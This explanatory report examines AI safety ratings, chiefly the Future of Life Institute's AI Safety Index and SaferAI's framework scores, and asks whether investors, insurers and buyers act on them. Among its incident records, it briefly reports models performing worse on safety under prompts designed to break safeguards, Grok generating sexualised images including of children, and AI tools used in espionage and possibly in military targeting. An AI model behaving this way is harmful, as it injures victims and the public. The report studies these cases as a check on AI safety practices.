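# How investors, insurers and buyers use published AI safety ratings, and whether the ratings track safety

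## What AI safety ratings are and how they could affect safety

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank for safety that an outside body gives an AI developer or its documents. Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside these companies, so raters gather public information, sometimes send the company a questionnaire, and turn the results into something non-specialists can compare. Raters hope the comparison will push developers to do better, partly through reputation and regulation and partly through the choices of investors, insurers, and the companies and governments that buy AI products.

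Safety ratings in this sense have several close relatives. The published judgements in circulation are of six kinds:

- Grades of companies, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel convened by a nonprofit gives nine developers letter grades.
- Scores of safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them for the nonprofit SaferAI.
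- Transparency scores, which measure how much a company discloses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported an average of about 40 points out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14.
- Benchmark tables, which rank models by their results on a fixed set of test questions or tasks.
- Certificates, passes for a product or organisation that meets a written standard, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The holder usually pays, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.
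- Companies' own safety documents. These are often missing: a research team looked at 30 leading AI agents and found formal safety documents about the agent itself for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

Transparency scores are easy to misread as safety scores. IBM's score of 95 means that it disclosed nearly everything the index covers, but the score doesn't measure how much harm IBM's models do. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the index.

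### Risk to the payer and harm to others

Investors want to know how a safety failure would affect their returns, so they count harm only if it hurts the company's finances, for example through lawsuits, bans or lost contracts.

An insurer wants to know expected claims, roughly the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. If a policyholder has a 2% chance of making a £500,000 claim in a year, the insurer expects to pay £10,000 and must charge more than that. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what premium. The insurer can also add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. If a policy excludes losses caused by AI, the insurer has little reason to care how safe the policyholder's AI is.

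Buyers want products that will not fail or embarrass them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) addresses this concern by promising that its model scorecards will give a company's leadership and customers confidence in the models the company approves. Stelling and colleagues similarly write that investors could use framework scores to assess their exposure, and that firms building on a model could learn what liabilities they might inherit. These are uses the publishers hope for. A use would be documented if a named fund, underwriter or purchasing office had changed a decision and given the rating as a reason.

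Investors, insurers and buyers are not asking how much harm the developer does to the public. Corporate reporting distinguishes between financial materiality and impact materiality. Under the first, a risk matters if it can cost the company or its investors money, and under the second, it matters if the company can harm other people, regardless of who pays. The European Union's reporting standards require large companies to consider both. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2025), a draft of the general standard from the body that advises the European Commission, bases the severity of an impact on its scale, its scope and how far it can be put right. These criteria don't include who bears the cost, and the draft states that an impact can be material without any financial effect on the company.

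Larkfield, an invented developer, lets anyone download its model. A gang removes the safeguards, runs the model on its own machines and uses it to defraud pensioners of £40 million. The victims cannot trace the scam to Larkfield, so nobody sues. Larkfield's hospital customers notice nothing and renew their contracts. The fraud does great harm but has almost no financial effect on Larkfield, so an investor, an insurer and a hospital could each study the company competently and find no problem. Courts and regulators can close this gap. If a new law made developers liable for such losses, the £40 million would appear in Larkfield's accounts and in its insurer's forecasts. Until then, a rating could predict the payer's risk very well and still be a poor guide to harm to others.

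ESG ratings are ambiguous in the same way. They score a company's environmental, social and governance record or risk, and are sold mainly to investors. A bad record is not necessarily a risk to shareholders.

### The chain from a rating to less harm

A rating does nothing to a model by itself. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied government rules that force organisations to publish facts about themselves, and described an "action cycle": people use the new information in their choices, the choices give the organisation a reason to improve, and the improvement reduces a risk. For AI safety ratings the cycle comes to four links, all of which must hold:

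1. Measurement: the rating measures safety.
2. Money: someone with money acts on the rating.
3. Conduct: the company notices and changes what it does.
4. Harm: the change reduces harm.

Even if each of the four links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 41% of the time.

Fung and colleagues give one case in which such a cycle seemed to work. In 1997, Los Angeles County adopted a system in which restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Public reporting of medical errors in hospitals did much worse. Errors were hard to define and easy to hide, and most patients still chose a hospital on the advice of their doctor and family. Fung and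 colleagues attribute much of the difference to whether people get the information when they are choosing and in a form that suits how they already choose, as diners do with a grade in the restaurant window.

AI ratings also rest on weaker evidence than restaurant grades. Los Angeles inspectors check the kitchen in person, whereas the Future of Life Institute works mainly from public material and a voluntary survey, and acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what individual companies claim.

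The measurement link fails when a company's score rises but its safety doesn't improve. Suppose Larkfield hires a good policy writer, who produces a sixty-page framework with risk thresholds and a promise of outside audits, and its framework score triples. The team that tests the models still has four people, and the thresholds are so high that no dangerous model would ever cross them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this, since they score whether a commitment is present and cannot tell whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual report of test results) after committing in its framework to share such results. The score can also underrate a company that is careful in private but writes little down.

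Now suppose that the score is accurate and low, but investors, insurers and buyers ignore it. Larkfield's model is cheap and writes good code, and the bank that buys it never looks at the grade. Larkfield sees no rating-driven demand, meaning money or contracts that move towards or away from a company because of its rating. If the bank leaves in the month the grade comes out, but does so because of an outage, the money link has still not held.

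Financial pressure may not be the strongest influence on companies' behaviour. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, reviews case studies of environmental disclosure rules and concludes that persuasion and economic pressure do not drive changes in behaviour, while rules with legal consequences show the most promise. Companies also sometimes change before outsiders respond, as did the chemical firms cited in *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), which cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public or the press had reacted. An AI developer could likewise improve for fear of a bad grade, and this effect would not appear in any contract.

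If the bank does leave over the grade, Larkfield's managers may decide that they have a public relations problem and hire public relations staff. Evidence on whether environmental ratings improve firms' conduct is mixed. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) used a rating agency's expansion of its coverage as a natural experiment on more than 650 American firms. The firms that improved most were those with poor ratings and cheap ways to improve. That is encouraging for ratings in general but less so for AI, where the cheap way to improve is likely to be writing a better document rather than delaying a release. Good grades can also do damage. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that firms which received favourable ratings in the early 1990s went on to perform worse.

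Finally, Larkfield might make a real change that does not reduce harm. It might train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, because the rater tests for that, while the injuries come from its agents giving patients the wrong dosage. Or the refusals might work, but the fraud gang switches to a competitor's model, so Larkfield's record improves and the pensioners lose the same money. Similarly, Weil and colleagues write that hospitals required to publish only some aspects of safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients. For this reason, Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects, meaning that people visibly change their behaviour, from an effective policy, whose effects serve its purpose.

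### How to tell whether a rating tracks safety

A rating is made up of indicators, which are single items that a rater scores, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Most indicators are process measures, which record what a company says or does to be safe, such as a policy, a test or a team. Outcome measures record harm that happened or was avoided, such as incidents, insurance claims or injuries.

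Benchmark results are better treated as process measures, because testing is a step taken to achieve safety, even though the results look like outcomes. A model can behave quite differently in a test than when someone is trying to misuse it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under standard use, but that every model tested performed worse on safety when prompts were designed to break its safeguards. Outcome measures can mislead too, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them honestly will seem worse than one that does neither.

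The usual first check on a rating is how closely different raters' scores for the same companies match. Raters can disagree even within one team. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, and its raters initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) before settling the rest by discussion. Different organisations can even rank companies in a different order. Stelling and colleagues put Meta's framework one point above Google DeepMind's, while AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker of developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both ratings could be right, because Stelling and colleagues scored only framework commitments, while AI Lab Watch looked at a broader range of practices.

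Close agreement between raters would not by itself show that their ratings track safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a test can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure. Similarly, raters who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake. For example, suppose a company's score is the sum of how safe it is, how well it documents itself, and each rater's own error, all unrelated to each other. If companies differ little in safety but a lot in documentation, the variances (a measure of spread) might be 1 for safety, 8 for documentation and 1 for error. Two raters' scores would then agree closely, with a correlation of 0.9, but each rater's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with actual safety.

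The numbers are invented, but the conditions are plausible. AI raters mostly read the same company documents, which they cannot verify. They also borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers do the grading. If the two agree about a framework, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two independent raters. Reviewers with similar views also tend to agree, whether they are right or wrong. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the institute's reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI, though those concerns may be entirely right.

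A test of predictive validity would settle whether the ratings track safety. It would check whether companies with better ratings later cause less harm, after adjusting for how many users they have and what people use their products for. Adjusting for size can reverse the result. If Larkfield has a B, 400 million users and 40 serious incidents in a year, and a competitor has a D, 20 million users and 10 incidents, then Larkfield has four times as many incidents but only a fifth as many per user. Adjusting for use matters too, because a million people asking for recipes run less risk than a million asking about medication.

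With so few companies, the test would be weak even with perfect incident records. For nine companies, the correlation between the order of the grades and the order of the harm rates must reach about 0.7 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a modest but real relationship would probably go undetected. For the catastrophes that worry many raters most, such as AI-enabled biological weapons, there is no series of past cases to check a rating against. The aviation industry could learn from its crashes, but Stelling and colleagues argue that the AI industry may not get that chance, because some of the harms could be irreversible. Their estimate of the value of better frameworks therefore assumes that framework quality "correlates with risk reduction".

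## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Since November 2024 it has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. The first graded six companies, and the latest, Summer 2026, grades nine. No Winter 2026 edition has appeared; last year's winter edition came out in December.

### How the institute grades a company

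The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, is new to the index.

For each company, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders' access to models before release.
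- Current Harms (9): four sets of safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, safeguards against tampering, incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published framework, on criteria borrowed from SaferAI.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure, plus three indicators on whistleblowing.
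- Information Sharing (10): technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying.

Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as model cards, research papers and press reports. To fill gaps, the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the agent incidents later that summer.

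Staff laid out the evidence in grading sheets with a column for each company. In the sheet on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's column describes tests involving nine biology experts and two chemistry experts. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned".

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute defines each grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments, little outside input and serious harms "mostly controlled". But the institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can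 base a grade mostly on benchmarks and another mostly on lawsuits.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0, and a plus adds or a minus subtracts about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight.

### Results and changes since winter

No company got an A in any domain, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The table compares the overall results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), then lists the summer's domain grades.

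| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
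| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek lost the most points, 0.55, while the top three companies' scores barely changed.

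The Existential Safety domain lowers every company's score. Even at the three leading companies, reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI. Without this domain, Anthropic's letter grades would average 2.8, a B-. A reader who thinks such AI is far off might prefer to exclude it. The institute includes the domain because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover existential risk strategy and prominent researchers consider planning for that risk urgent.

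OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute appears to round its letter grades down, since Anthropic's 2.66 remains a C+ although it is closer to the 2.7 of a B-.

A single reviewer could have caused the fall in OpenAI's score. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them marks OpenAI a full letter lower than before, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. Robert Trager, an Oxford governance researcher, joined the panel for this edition, so scores could have shifted this much even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers all gave a C or a mixture of As and Fs.

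Rounding also explains why the published overall scores differ from the averages of the published letters. Anthropic's six domain letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The institute probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it prints the letters. For example, if four reviewers gave Anthropic B+, B, B- and C+ for its safety framework, the average would be 2.825. The table would show a B-, or 2.7, but the overall score would be calculated using 2.825. Anthropic's letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.9. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the letters, which is what rounding down would produce.

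### How much the incident record counts

The index covers past harm mainly through one indicator, which the institute added for this edition. This indicator covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. The other 36 indicators mostly cover tests, policies, disclosures and business decisions.

If reviewers weigh the nine indicators in Current Harms equally, the incident record makes up one ninth of one sixth of the overall score, or about 2%. A company whose incident record fell from the best score (4.0) to the worst (0) would lose only 0.07 points overall. On the same assumption, the three whistleblowing indicators make up 12.5%, nearly seven times as much.

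Reviewers were free to weigh indicators unequally, and they probably did. The institute reports that real-world harms lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results. xAI matched Google DeepMind on three of the four benchmark indicators and beat it on the fourth, yet got an F in Current Harms while Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers criticised xAI over its Grok chatbot, which, according to researchers cited in the grading sheets, produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incidents, because Google DeepMind also has better watermarking and xAI already had an F in winter, before the incident indicator existed. Even if reviewers had graded the domain on incidents alone, a fall from C to F would have lowered a company's overall score by only a third of a point.

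OpenAI's grade in Current Harms rose from C- to C in the edition that introduced the incident record. OpenAI's entry in that record includes a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and lawsuits over a suicide and a fatal overdose. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the shooter's conversations as an imminent risk and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI only banned the account.

Anthropic's grade also rose, from C+ to B-. Its entry in the index mentions an espionage campaign that used the company's coding tool, and press reports that its Claude model may have helped select targets in a US strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Reviewers criticised the company's military work but credited it with strong benchmark results and firm limits on domestic surveillance.

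Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called the school strike a central contradiction in the index. The scoring helps explain it, because military use is one of nine indicators in its domain, as is the incident record. A company can therefore do badly on both and still rank first. The top-ranked company received only a C+.

The incident record is hard to compare across companies because it includes a jury's finding against Meta, untested allegations against others, and attacks that companies suffered rather than caused. Mistral's only entry is an incident in which hackers stole its source code. Anthropic's espionage case is public because Anthropic investigated it and published the results. The institute also does not adjust the entries for how many people use each company's products.

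The institute accepts part of this criticism. It warns that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the scope of harm, because harms such as AI-related psychosis are hard to measure or attribute to one company. It treats benchmark results as a floor and plans to cover more kinds of harm in later editions.

### Credit for disclosure

The institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to trust their survey answers, such as OpenAI's statement that it has formal plans for responding to safety incidents and staff on call. The institute calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. The index also omits some important practices, including spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

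"Not Mentioned" in Mistral's column could mean that Mistral never tested its model for help with biological weapons, or that it ran the tests but didn't publish the results. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A company may therefore be able to raise its grade by publishing the results of tests it already runs.

There is a good case for grading companies on disclosure, because outsiders can't correct a company's misreading of a test they can't see. Disclosure is also increasingly a legal duty, as laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It can also expose a company's weaknesses. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to its internal use of a model, and its disclosure showed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad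 internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks earlier.

The three leading companies got their best grades in Information Sharing, the domain most directly about disclosure. Removing this domain would lower Anthropic's average letter grade from 2.55 to 2.4 but leave the top four companies in the same order.

Two indicators in that domain are harder to defend as measures of safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. If reviewers weigh the domain's ten indicators equally, each makes up about 1.7% of the overall score, and these two together count for nearly twice as much as the incident record.

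The institute uses the survey to supplement public information, particularly on whistleblowing and external testing, and treats answering it as voluntary cooperation. This is reasonable, since a company that answers puts claims on the record that journalists and employees can later challenge. The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, and their answers give reviewers more to credit. The survey indicator alone could also have decided one of the ranks. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. Getting full marks on the indicator instead of none would raise a company's score by about 0.07.

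The superintelligence statement is different because endorsing it means taking a position on policy. A company could test its models carefully and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. The institute groups endorsement with other voluntary steps, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and argues more generally that companies need to plan for extreme risks now. But the institute also campaigns on AI, with projects such as a Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it is partly grading companies on whether they agree with it.

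The emphasis on voluntary documents may also favour American companies, which often make public safety commitments, over Chinese companies, which face more binding rules. The institute recognises this and gives reviewers summaries of Chinese law and the relevant European and American state rules. Reviewers decide how much credit a company deserves for following them.

### How companies have responded

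Mistral objected to its last place, telling the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit, because Mistral lets users download and modify its models. One indicator counts against companies that release their best models this way without tamper-resistant safeguards, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that people run on their own machines or monitor how they use it. Another indicator gives credit for the same release because users who run a model themselves can keep their data private.

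But openness doesn't explain the rest of Mistral's grades. An open developer can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. Mistral also had the worst results on all four benchmark indicators, while Z.ai, which also releases its leading model openly, had the best result on one of them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey.

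Some companies improved their practices between the two editions. Meta published a safety framework with more detail on how people might misuse its models, and ran more internal and external tests. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and risks from using models inside the company.

The institute lists these changes as progress but doesn't attribute them to its grades, so they don't show that the index works. Its own account suggests other causes. Companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude after a leadership reshuffle.

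The index has had a clearer effect on disclosure. Cumming (2025) announced in the institute's press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. The institute publishes the answers in full, so the survey has at least made new information public.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors do. The pause pledge was one of the commitments that reviewers cared about most. Axios interpreted the findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

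The grades barely reflect this retreat. Anthropic weakened a central promise in its framework, and one reviewer wrote that the change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks still rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers also judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies', with outside reviews of its risk reports, and a small change in the underlying score could have been enough to raise the letter grade.

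A researcher could test whether the index changes companies' behaviour by comparing graded companies with similar ungraded ones, much as Chatterji and Toffel did with environmental ratings. Mistral's addition to the index allows a small version of this test. If Mistral publishes a safety framework before the next edition and an ungraded developer under the same European rules does not, it would be more plausible that the index influenced Mistral.

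## SaferAI's scores for company safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, scores one document from each developer, its safety framework. It examines the frameworks in far more detail than the Future of Life Institute, which borrows SaferAI's criteria.

### What a safety framework contains

A framework usually covers two to four dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need extra protection. It then describes that protection, which includes security against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse by users. It should also explain what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the protection is ready, such as stop training the model or delay its release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,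 a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, also lists a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

Some thresholds are precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met when a leap as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace holds for several months. Most companies' thresholds are vaguer. For example, they refer to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without explaining how much help would be meaningful.

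At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues, who carried out SaferAI's study, count twelve that published one and six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

### How SaferAI scores a framework

The criteria come from a scheme for managing AI risk that SaferAI itself proposed, borrowing from other fields of risk management. Under this scheme, a developer would do most of the work before the final training run begins. SaferAI turned it into 65 criteria in four areas:

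- Risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, which test results trigger action and when it will stop.
- Risk treatment: what protections it will use and how it will check that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them.

Each area makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within an area, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. A company can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion. It gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. SaferAI gives more credit for firm wording, such as "we will", than for tentative wording, such as "we may consider".

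One criterion covers audits by outsiders. Stelling and colleagues gave these marks, among others:

- 10% to Google DeepMind, which mentions that it might involve outside experts but doesn't commit to an audit.
- 25% to Cohere, a developer that refers to independent attempts to break into its systems.
- 50% to OpenAI, which requires outside checks of its security and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows its framework.
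- 75% to Anthropic, which promised a review by outsiders about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures.
- 90% to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which promised annual external audits of its compliance and outside advice on its assessments.

The difference between the top two marks is debatable. G42 also promised only to have its compliance audited, and elsewhere in its framework it qualifies the outside advice with "as deemed appropriate". The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. This is a conflict of interest, and G42's mark may also show how much easier it is to score well with help from people who know the criteria.

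Readers can check such judgements. For each of the 780 scores (twelve companies on 65 criteria), the study gives the passage it is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

### The results

In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. A later study by Stelling and colleagues covered twelve companies and gave those four almost the same scores.

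| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
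| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that the company is a third as safe as it should be.

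Companies do worst on analysis and evaluation. SaferAI wants each company to set a risk limit that states both the severity of harm and the probability it would accept, such as less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. No company does this. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but scores only 10% on this criterion because it states no probability. Setting a probability may be hard, since nobody has good methods for estimating the chance of such harms.

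Governance is different because banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Of the twelve companies, only G42 has a management committee dedicated to AI risk, and seven score 0% on internal audit.

If a company adopted its competitors' best passage on every criterion, it would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger commitments are feasible. But it also means that a typical company could raise its score this much by copying text, without running any new tests. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers received the best mark. They suggest that leading developers could learn from these companies, or that smaller companies can promise more because they face less pressure to deliver.

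Comparisons with SaferAI's earlier ratings are unreliable. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced the first ratings, which were grades out of 5. In that round, in October 2024, Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). By July 2025, Meta was ahead. The first round counted research papers and model cards as well as frameworks, while the second counted only frameworks, although Semafor describes them as the same analysis. Google DeepMind may have lost its lead largely because SaferAI stopped giving it credit for its research. The company pointed out that the July scores leave out some of its safety work.

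### The case for grading documents

Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, told Semafor that companies at first weren't writing down their plans. Once a plan is in writing, outsiders can compare it with other companies' plans and notice when it changes. Stelling and colleagues also argue that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. Scoring one document per company also stops large developers from gaining an advantage by publishing more.

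Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, and the new versions were weaker in several places. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In its new version, it removed the number and the dates, and replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the marks on the affected criteria.

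But the overall scores can hide these changes. Google DeepMind scored 20% both in July 2025, before its September rewrite, and in the later study, which took the rewrite into account. Improvements elsewhere in the document presumably made up for the losses. The detailed marks are therefore more useful than the total for checking whether a company is backing away from a promise.

### Whether companies keep their promises

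A framework can constrain a company only if the company doesn't change it when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence but not xAI's reasons. The company may have decided that the thresholds were poorly chosen, but either way they did not prevent the release.

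Other evidence suggests a gap between policy and conduct. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that bars a person from criticising the company. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% on its criterion for advisory committees because OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group. SaferAI gave OpenAI only 50% on a separate criterion for whether anyone can challenge management.

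Broader reviews have reached similar conclusions. *Second key update* (2025), written by the independent experts behind the International AI Safety Report and published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed". In a study of 16 companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, the average company earned only about half the available marks. The scores had to be based on what companies disclosed, so some of the missing marks may reflect secrecy rather than broken promises.

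None of this establishes whether companies with better frameworks behave more carefully, a question Stelling and colleagues leave to future research. Researchers could start by counting how often high and low scorers keep a promise that is easy to check, such as publishing test results with every major release.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The old version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of these reports.

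Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind, which would be bad for safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the company's announcement, adds that governments had been slow to act and that some of the security the old policy would eventually have required may be impossible for one company to achieve without government help.

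The change is smaller in some ways than it sounds. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Some stricter measures for future models became recommendations for the whole industry. The old pledge also had an escape clause. If a competitor built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

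The blogger Zvi sees a larger loss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He wrote that it promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He has a point, because an outsider could have caught Anthropic breaking the old pledge but would find it hard to show that the company had broken a promise to argue well.

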